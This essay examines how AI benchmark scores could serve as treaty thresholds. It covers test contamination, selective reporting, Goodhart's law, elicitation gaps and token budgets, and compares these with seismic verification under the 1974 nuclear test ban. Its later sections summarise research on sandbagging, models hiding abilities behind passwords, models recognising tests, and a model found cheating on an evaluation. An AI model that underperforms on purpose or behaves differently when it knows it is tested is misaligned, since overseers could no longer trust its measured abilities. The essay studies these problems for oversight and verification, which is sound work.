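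Near-copies of test problems are hard to filter out of training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found near-copies of every problem in one programming benchmark and of 76% of the problems in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed near-copies. Inspectors would also have trouble proving intent, because developers train models on programming problems to make them better at programming. An inspector could test the model on a related benchmark that its developer had no reason to prepare for. A large gap between the two scores would be suspicious, but it could also mean that the second benchmark measures a different skill.

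Another approach, called "train-before-test", is to train every model on the same practice questions just before the test, so that none has an advantage from familiarity. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) says that results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which practice questions the testers choose, and proposes a version that needs no separate practice set. Under a treaty, either version would require the developer to let inspectors train its model, which is a much bigger concession than letting them ask it questions.

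### Reporting one result out of many

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. They collected random contests from the site and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

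Singh and colleagues tested how much a company gains from extra tries by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. The difference was well within the margin of error, so a company can get a higher score by chance if it tries again. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

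Their paper gives conflicting figures for how much a company could gain from many tries, but the gain can be estimated roughly. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11. On average, the best score among 27 identical copies would be too high by about two standard errors, or just over 20 points, purely by chance.

A developer can select for a low score just as easily as for a high one. Suppose ten versions of a model would each solve 55% of tasks like those in Test T. Their scores on its 200 tasks would vary by chance, with a standard error of 3.5 points. If those errors were independent, the lowest of the ten scores would average about 49.6%. A developer allowed to choose which version to submit could therefore use chance variation alone to stay just under the 50% threshold in the example clause. An outsider couldn't detect this from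 the submitted score, because the test run itself would be valid. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting the number of private versions, for instance to three at a time. A treaty would have to count every run and define which versions are separate models.

### Goodhart's law in a treaty

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. A release condition has the same form as the paper's example of a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a measure, M, and accepts every case in which M is above some threshold.

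In the simplest variant, regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus random error:

M = G + error

Choosing cases with a high M then also means choosing cases with lucky errors. Suppose that models' true refusal rates for dangerous requests average 90%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the error in Test R has a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true rate of a model that scores 99% is

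90 + (4² / (4² + 3²)) × (99 − 90) = 95.8

So a release condition set at 99% would let through models that comply with about four dangerous requests in a hundred instead of one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure. Its harm depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough, pushing the measure further can damage the goal.

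Extremal Goodhart occurs when a pattern holds in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Between 60% and 90% on Test R, a higher score might mean that a model is better at recognising danger, but the models that reach 99% might be those that refuse anything containing the word "toxin". They would answer a dangerous question that avoided the word. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

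The regulator can also break the pattern itself, which is called causal Goodhart. A secretariat that wanted smaller countries' developers to qualify might publish thousands of practice questions for Test R. Scores would rise, but judging by MuSR, the models might only have improved at questions in that style. The score would no longer be good evidence of how a model responds to other dangerous requests, even though nobody had tried to cheat.

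In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits a measure for aims that differ from those of the people who set it. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A treaty that lifts a restriction when a model scores 99% on Test R creates a similar incentive, and a developer might respond by training a model specifically for the test.

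### Which errors the developer wants

Under a release condition, the developer has little reason to search its training data for leaked questions. It also has a strong incentive to train the model on similar questions and submit the version that happens to score best. A team with several finished models may do this in good faith, choosing the one with the best test result and believing it is the safest. The same distortions have different consequences under a ceiling trigger.

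| What happens | Ceiling trigger | Release condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers leak into the training data | Training may stop too early | The restriction may end too early |
| The developer trains on similar tasks | Training may stop too early, so the developer avoids it | The restriction may end too early |
| The developer chooses which version to submit | It submits the lowest scorer, and training may continue too long | It submits the highest scorer, and the restriction may end too early |

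A leak could realistically cause a false alarm. If a treaty had set a ceiling trigger at 40% on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini would have set it off on the original tasks, where it scored 46.8%, but not on the disguised ones, where it scored 35.6%. Unlike a release condition, a ceiling trigger gives developers a good reason to keep test questions out of their training data. But it could also give a rival government a reason to publish the questions, hoping that developers in other countries would collect them by accident and their models would cross the threshold.

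A developer with a high score could also claim that its model had memorised the answers, and sometimes this would be true. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened several SWE-bench tests for tasks that its Opus 4.7 model seemed to have memorised, and left those tasks out of its headline scores. That is reasonable in a product announcement, but under a treaty each company would ask to exclude different tasks, and the secretariat would have to decide which requests were justified.

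A ceiling trigger gives developers a more worrying option than training on clean data. They could comply while giving up the least capability by making a model that is weak on the tested tasks and strong at everything else, including similar work that the test doesn't cover. The MuSR result suggests that training can raise a score on one benchmark with little effect on related ones. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test whether training can lower a score as selectively. If it can, a company could satisfy the example clause while its model remained as dangerous as before. A model that underperformed by its own choice would be a further problem, but this method doesn't require one.

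### Keeping the questions secret

The obvious remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks developers never see. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but a private test set, because contamination can't be undone. A held-out test also makes it harder for a developer to try many versions of a model and submit the one that scored highest by chance, since the developer can't run the test privately. But secrecy removes one advantage of a fixed threshold, because a developer could no longer run Test T during training to see how close its model was to 50%.

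Private tests are also expensive. OpenAI describes privately written tasks with expert grading as "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Keeping the questions secret is also hard. If the model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer receives the questions and can keep them. Companies that served their own models on Chatbot Arena could collect every prompt the site sent them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can reach training data indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output. A sponsor may also get access, as OpenAI did when it funded FrontierMath.

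Keeping the test secret may cause even greater diplomatic problems. A state would have to accept that its companies must stop training when a model scores 50% on tasks that the state's own experts can't read. The SWE-bench audits give it good reason to hesitate. Outsiders could check those tasks because they were public, but it still took OpenAI a year and a half to publish its audit of the first set. A secret test with the same share of faults might stay in force for much longer. Each party could appoint a few experts to read the tasks under strict confidentiality, but every additional reader might leak them, and a government could appoint a reader specifically to help its own developers.

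### Replacing the questions

A rotating task bank avoids some of these problems by using new tasks for each round of testing and publishing the old ones. States could then check whether a past decision rested on faulty tasks, though a company might already have stopped training for six months because of that decision.

The secretariat would have to keep writing tasks, and each batch would probably be small. Chen and colleagues used a monthly batch of 110 tasks from a benchmark that adds new bugs continuously. For a model that solves half of them, the margin of error is about nine points either way, compared with about four on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each batch would also have to be as hard as the last, or the secretariat would need to link the scores statistically.

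New batches of questions can also repeat old ones. Chatbot Arena gets its questions from the public, and Singh and colleagues found that a considerable share of each month's questions were copies or near-copies of earlier ones. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped only a little on other tasks. A developer that has studied last year's batches of Test T may do better on this year's for the same reason.

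Disguising old tasks would be cheaper than writing new ones, because a computer can generate a different version for every test. Renaming the code lowered the models' scores by six to seven points, while rewording the bug descriptions lowered them by at most two. The full disguise also made the tests more expensive to run. DeepSeek's model had to read about 3.5 times as much text, mostly because it spent longer navigating the code.

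### A secret test on a secret model

Developers don't want to hand over their models to the secretariat, which wouldn't want to show them its questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read.

The sealed environment first loads published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running, so both sides can check it before they send anything. The secretariat then sends the encrypted test, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The environment decrypts both, runs the test and releases a single combined result. It also publishes a signed record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to confirm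 that a company is running the model it submitted, or that two countries' models took the same test, without seeing the contents of the models or the test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype on Amazon's hardware with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's multiple of 21.7 covers only the switch from a GPU to a general-purpose processor, and the sealed environment roughly doubles the cost again.) DeepSeek's model wrote about 14,500 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified. At the prototype's speed, each of the 500 tasks would take more than two hours.

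Newer GPUs can run sealed environments themselves, which the researchers expect to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. But they found no support for spreading a model across several GPUs, which the largest models need. The researchers had to compress even the small model to fit it into memory. It scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU in the sealed environment, compared with 58.9% uncompressed on the GPU. They attribute the gap to the compression and a smaller limit on text length. If a treaty set a ceiling trigger at 55%, an official test in the sealed environment would have missed this model, even though its uncompressed score was above the ceiling.

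Everyone would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese developer might not want to put its best model inside American hardware, or an American developer inside Chinese hardware. The parties could run the test on several manufacturers' chips and compare the results, which would make a false score harder to produce. But a flaw in any one of those chips could then expose both the model and the questions.

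The sealed environment also makes the score harder to check. When institutes disagreed about Llama's mathematics results, they found the cause by reading the transcripts together, and METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining what the model had done. Nobody can make these checks if the environment releases only a combined result. The parties could agree to release transcripts to a few inspectors, but the transcripts would contain the questions. A government whose company had to stop could confirm from the signed record that a particular model scored 52% on the agreed test, but not whether ten of those points came from leaked answers or from tests that accepted unfinished work.

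## When the score understates what a model can do

Under a ceiling trigger, a developer has good reason to complain if leaked answers have raised its model's score, but not if the score is too low, because it can then carry on training. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the best score the same model could reach. If a model solves 35% of the tasks in Test T when inspectors test it, but could solve 50% with better tools and more time, the gap is 15 points.

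Nobody can measure exactly how far a score understates a model's ability, because nobody knows the best score the model could get. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that an untried prompt might bring out an ability the model seemed to lack. Testers can only change something and see how far the score rises. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

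### Harnesses and tools

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results came from a change of harness. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that on certain tasks for AI agents, elicitation affected the results much more than the version of the model did. But a harness with more features doesn't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom let models delegate work to copies of themselves and search 476,000 mathematics papers, although neither feature had improved accuracy on a similar benchmark. They kept both because future models may make better use of them.

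*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the size of such gains. It reviewed published improvements to finished models, including web browsers, better prompts, and software that picks the best of several answers. It compared them by estimating how much more training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. For most improvements the answer was more than 5 times as much, and for some more than 20 times. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform, on the right task, like one trained with 5 × 10²⁴. The paper included no new experiments, and the models it covered are now very old. Testers have since measured the effect of one source of the gap, the computing budget, much more directly.

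### The computing budget during a test

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write in each attempt, partly to save money. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which UK AISI and the evaluator Irregular raised the limits on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

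UK AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with a budget of 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget added the same amount, about 5.4 points, the model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens. If a treaty halted training at 20%, this model would be well under the threshold with 2 million tokens, just under it with 10 million and far over it with 50 million.

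The effect is just as large for time horizons. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the most capable models, that length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget stops models from finishing the tasks that would show a long horizon. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

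Outside hacking, the gains from more inference compute vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five public benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
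| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already give models large budgets on them. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. Even so, no single correction for a small budget would suit every test, since it would have to be about 12 points for one and almost nothing for another.

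McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer, which raised the share of tasks they eventually solved by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. That feedback seems too generous for an exam, but it is realistic for hacking because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

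Token budgets matter more for newer models. For models released over the past year, UK AISI found that the hacking horizon grew about 60% faster when it tested them with 50 million tokens rather than 2.5 million. A secretariat that always used the smaller budget would underestimate how capable the models were and would expect to need a harder test later than it actually would.

A low budget could also distort a comparison of models' offensive and defensive abilities. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), more spending raised models' scores on an offensive hacking benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. If inspectors tested both abilities on a low budget, they would underestimate how useful the models are to attackers relative to defenders.

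Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to keep the token budget low. AISI acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens "artificially lowers success rates". Without the cap, the latest models solve so many of its tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the test useful for comparing models, but a ceiling trigger requires a measure of the most a model can do.

### Five Erdős problems for $220,000

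Extra spending can raise a model's score, though sometimes only by a little. One example is Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the official run, which cost roughly $20,000, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each problem and solved two. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that it solved five across all attempts, some of which had larger budgets or a different harness. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

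The share of problems solved rose from 3% to 7%. A trigger at 5% would have missed the model in the official run. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems solved none of them, so there is no sign that another $200,000 would have taken Astra anywhere near 50%. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by people and by any AI system, so we can't tell from it how many Astra could have found.

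The official score also depended on OpenAI's prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch's software calculated spending using an older model's prices. Attempts it stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Astra disproved a third conjecture during this run, but they didn't count it because the disproof cost $405 at the real prices, over the $300 limit. If OpenAI had charged half as much for Astra, the official score would have been three problems instead of two.

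### Refusals left on

A score can understate a model's ability most when the model refuses to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released version scored zero on one written biology test because it refused the questions. After OpenAI trained a private copy to stop refusing and to be better at biology, the copy scored above human experts.

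Whether a treaty should count the zero caused by refusals depends on what the treaty restricts. If the concern is what the public can get from a company's website, it makes sense to leave the refusals on, because they are part of the product. But the example clause restricts training because of what the model can do, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Protocol P would therefore have to require testing a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI could produce one without harming the model's general abilities.

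### Can testers recover a hidden ability?

Refusals are at least visible in the transcript, but a sandbagging model would give wrong answers that looked like its best effort. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a developer that made its model do this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors.

Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because researchers don't know how well those models could do. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could measure the models' true ability by using the password, and they then tried to recover that ability without it.

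Fine-tuning usually worked. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This would be a problem for inspectors whose own experts can't do the task, as would be the case with the models of most concern under a treaty. Rewarding the model for good answers can often replace demonstrations, but someone still has to recognise a good answer.

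*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover them, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, failed. A follow-up paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), reports these results.

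Le and colleagues then got a version of steering to work by setting an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of pushing it in some direction. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On three models from the original study, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It recovered nothing from another kind of model in that study. The method also needs examples of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues got from these models by using the password, which an inspector wouldn't have. Fine-tuning is still the most widely used strong method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

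All these researchers knew that their models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic exercise that UK AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on certain tests and three were honest but behaved oddly in other ways. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

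The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It identified the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

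Inspectors don't have to prove deceit to apply a score trigger. Protocol P could require them to fine-tune every model on a few demonstrations and use the higher of the scores from before and after. They could then avoid accusing a government's company of cheating based on an odd transcript. In the exercise, however, training on demonstrations from one test didn't restore performance on another, so inspectors would need demonstrations for each test.

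The results are also less reassuring than the recovery rates suggest. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Both of the final sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and the practice and final games included only ten models in total, too few to estimate how often inspectors would succeed.

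### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model would have to recognise that it was taking a test, and models are getting better at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

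This measurement has an elicitation gap too. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the questions that worked best for each one, understated the score by up to 0.08.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that the same work found a large increase after training aimed at capabilities, without any training against scheming. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates depend on the test, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare in its own tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation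 Awareness* (2026) says the rates may not be a reliable measure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one study in which adding remarks about being tested to open-weight models' reasoning had little effect on their answers. In another, such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. Much of this evidence concerns safe behaviour, not ability, so it is a more immediate problem for a release condition than for a ceiling trigger. A model might refuse 99% of the dangerous requests in Test R partly because it has recognised the test. For a ceiling trigger, the studies show that models have one of the skills that sandbagging requires, but they don't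 show that models sandbag.

### How a score expires

A model can cross a legal threshold long after its test, even if its weights never change. Suppose a model scores 30% with 50 million tokens per task, as in UK AISI's illustration, and the treaty's threshold is 35%. If the price of a token halves, the same budget buys twice as many tokens. If each doubling still adds 5.4 points, the model now scores just over 35%. A better harness could raise the score by as much, and do so suddenly.

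The example clause would not address this, because it halts "further training" and the developer finished training this model before anyone tested it. The treaty would need a separate duty for finished models, such as restricting access to them, and that duty would be useless for an open-weight model that thousands of people had already copied. Davidson and colleagues also note that many actors can improve a finished model. A model might therefore cross the threshold because of changes its developer didn't make.

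### Requiring more effort from testers

Protocol P could require a minimum amount of elicitation. The safety framework quoted above calls for the highest system settings, a version with almost no refusals, and the best harness available at the time. But two governments could easily disagree about which harness is the best available. The protocol could name a particular harness and token limit instead, but those requirements would start to go out of date immediately.

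The protocol could instead specify when to stop. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model's results still improve with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when a tenfold increase in the budget would add less than one point. A treaty could adopt that figure and require inspectors to keep raising the budget until growth fell below it. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, however, all ten models were still improving faster than this at 50 million tokens, so inspectors would have needed a larger budget.

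They could afford to go somewhat further. UK AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the 200 tasks in Test T would cost around $10,000, and even ten times that would be a small sum for a government. Expertise is a harder problem than money, because a model's developer usually knows best how to get a high score from it but wants a low one under a ceiling trigger.

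OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how far a developer can go to find out what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was still weaker overall than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the level that the company classes as "High" risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached that level. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

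This is better evidence than a test of the released version, which scored zero on the biology test it refused to answer. But OpenAI chose the training data and reported the results itself, when it wanted to release the model. An outsider can't easily tell whether another team would have got more out of the model. Inspectors would need either their own comparable training software or the developer's help under close supervision.

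Fine-tuning can also make the score too high. As the MuSR experiment showed, practice on a test's questions can raise the score without improving related skills. A developer could fairly object that the inspectors had taught its model to pass Test T. Using only a few demonstrations would reduce this problem but might leave more of the model's ability hidden.

Retesting deals with expiry more directly. A treaty could require inspectors to retest every model still in use, either annually or whenever a much better harness appears, using the tools and prices of the time. METR needs one to two weeks per model, so this would be manageable for dozens of models. But a model that is legal one year could become restricted the next without its developer having changed anything, so developers might reasonably ask for a period of notice.

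### Lowering the trigger by a safety margin

If testers can't close the gap, drafters can allow for it by setting the legal trigger below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose the parties agree that a model is dangerous once it can solve 50% of the tasks in Test T at its best. They assume a 15-point gap, so they set the trigger at 35%. The table shows what happens if the real gap is smaller or larger.

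| True gap | Best score of a model that measures 35% | Measured score of a model whose best is 50% | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% | 45% | The developer, which has to stop 10 points before the danger line |
| 15 points | 50% | 35% | Nobody, because the margin is right |
| 30 points | 65% | 20% | Everyone the model could harm, because training continues for up to 15 points past the danger line |

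The equation behind Epoch's capability scale gives a rough estimate of the time involved. With a slope of 0.1, going from 40% to 50% takes about 4 points of capability, and going from 50% to 65% takes about 6. If the leading companies gain five points in four months, the first error would stop a developer about three months early and the second would stop it about five months late. Stopping three months early could cost a company a lot of money. Whether stopping late would be worse depends on how much more dangerous a model becomes during five months of training past the danger line, which Test T can't measure.

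A state with leading AI companies would probably argue for a gap of 5 points, and its rivals for 30. The evidence would tend to favour the rivals, because the known gap grows whenever a tester finds a way to raise a score, but no test can prove that a model couldn't score higher. The companies' best evidence for a small gap would be a score that has stopped rising despite larger budgets, better tools and fine-tuning. They could already show that larger budgets no longer raise scores on HealthBench, but they couldn't show this for UK AISI's hacking tasks.

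A fixed margin also wouldn't stay right for long. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a 15-point margin that suited last year's models might be too small for next year's. Sampling error would need a separate allowance. For a release condition, the margin has to be added to the target instead of subtracted from it, which may push the trigger above 100%. If the parties want a true refusal rate of 99% and think models behave five points better in tests, the trigger would have to be 104%.

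Using the same margin for every developer is also unfair to the careful ones. A developer that tests its model thoroughly might have a gap of 5 points, and would have to stop when its model could reach 40%. Another that does the bare minimum might have a gap of 30, and could continue until its model could reach 65%. The parties could reduce this incentive to test poorly by making the margin depend on the testing. It could be 5 points, for instance, if inspectors have fine-tuned the model themselves and raised the budget until the score levelled off, and 30 if they have seen only the developer's own results. A developer that wanted to keep training would then have a reason to let inspectors test its model.

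## How fixed numbers fared in three other international regimes

A safety margin is another number for governments to agree on and later change, and they have negotiated over numbers before. In early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each figure reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks didn't produce a complete ban. The article applies this history to AI but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". The same caution applies to the limits on bomb tests, computer exports and steroids, whose histories show how a fixed number holds up over time but not whether rival states would want one for AI.

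### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from outside the Soviet Union. The limit was probably set at 150 because that interfered least with the American weapons programme. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), an account by a Soviet negotiator, says that the Soviet delegation had left the number to the two leaders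 and expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons.

Neither country could put instruments next to the other's bombs, so each had to infer the yield from seismic waves. Seismologists measure the size of the waves at many stations and average the results into a magnitude, mb, on a logarithmic scale. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, explains that this was a problem because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it strongly.

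Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a Soviet test exactly at the limit has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets

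log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.669

which makes Y about 467 kilotons. A lawful test would look more than three times too large. The Americans had early warning of this. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300.

The remedy is to subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes before using the Nevada formula. When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that a correction was necessary. According to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), the evidence pointed to a correction of at least 0.40, but the government settled on 0.2 "by bureaucratic fiat".

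| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

The panel chose a low value to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet explosions. This safety margin, like one a drafter might use for an elicitation gap, made tests near the limit look like violations. Critics of the treaty thought even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused Carter of introducing it to avoid challenging Moscow, and added that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the limit by about a factor of two. With a correction of 0.2, a lawful test at the limit would appear to exceed it by roughly the same factor.

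The estimates also had random error. American officials described them as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had central estimates above 150. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would have cut the factor from 2 to 1.5, but it would not have corrected for the difference between the sites, just as running Test T more often does not correct for a bad harness.

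From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. When Congress asked the director of the arms control agency for the reasoning in 1988, he treated uncertainty as evidence of a violation, replying that the United States couldn't verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine blame agencies that wanted to keep testing and were also responsible for judging whether a test limit could be verified. Neither is neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study.

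The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation, but not a few slight ones. Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest explosions averaged about 175 kilotons, even with a correction of 0.45. That average could mean slight breaches, unusual rock or a correction that was still too small.

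To settle the matter, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify partly because they doubted the yield estimates. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988, the same year they measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Reagan administration's preferred method, CORRTEX, measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a nearby hole. It gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, an apparent breach, while the Soviet seismic method gave 140. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit.

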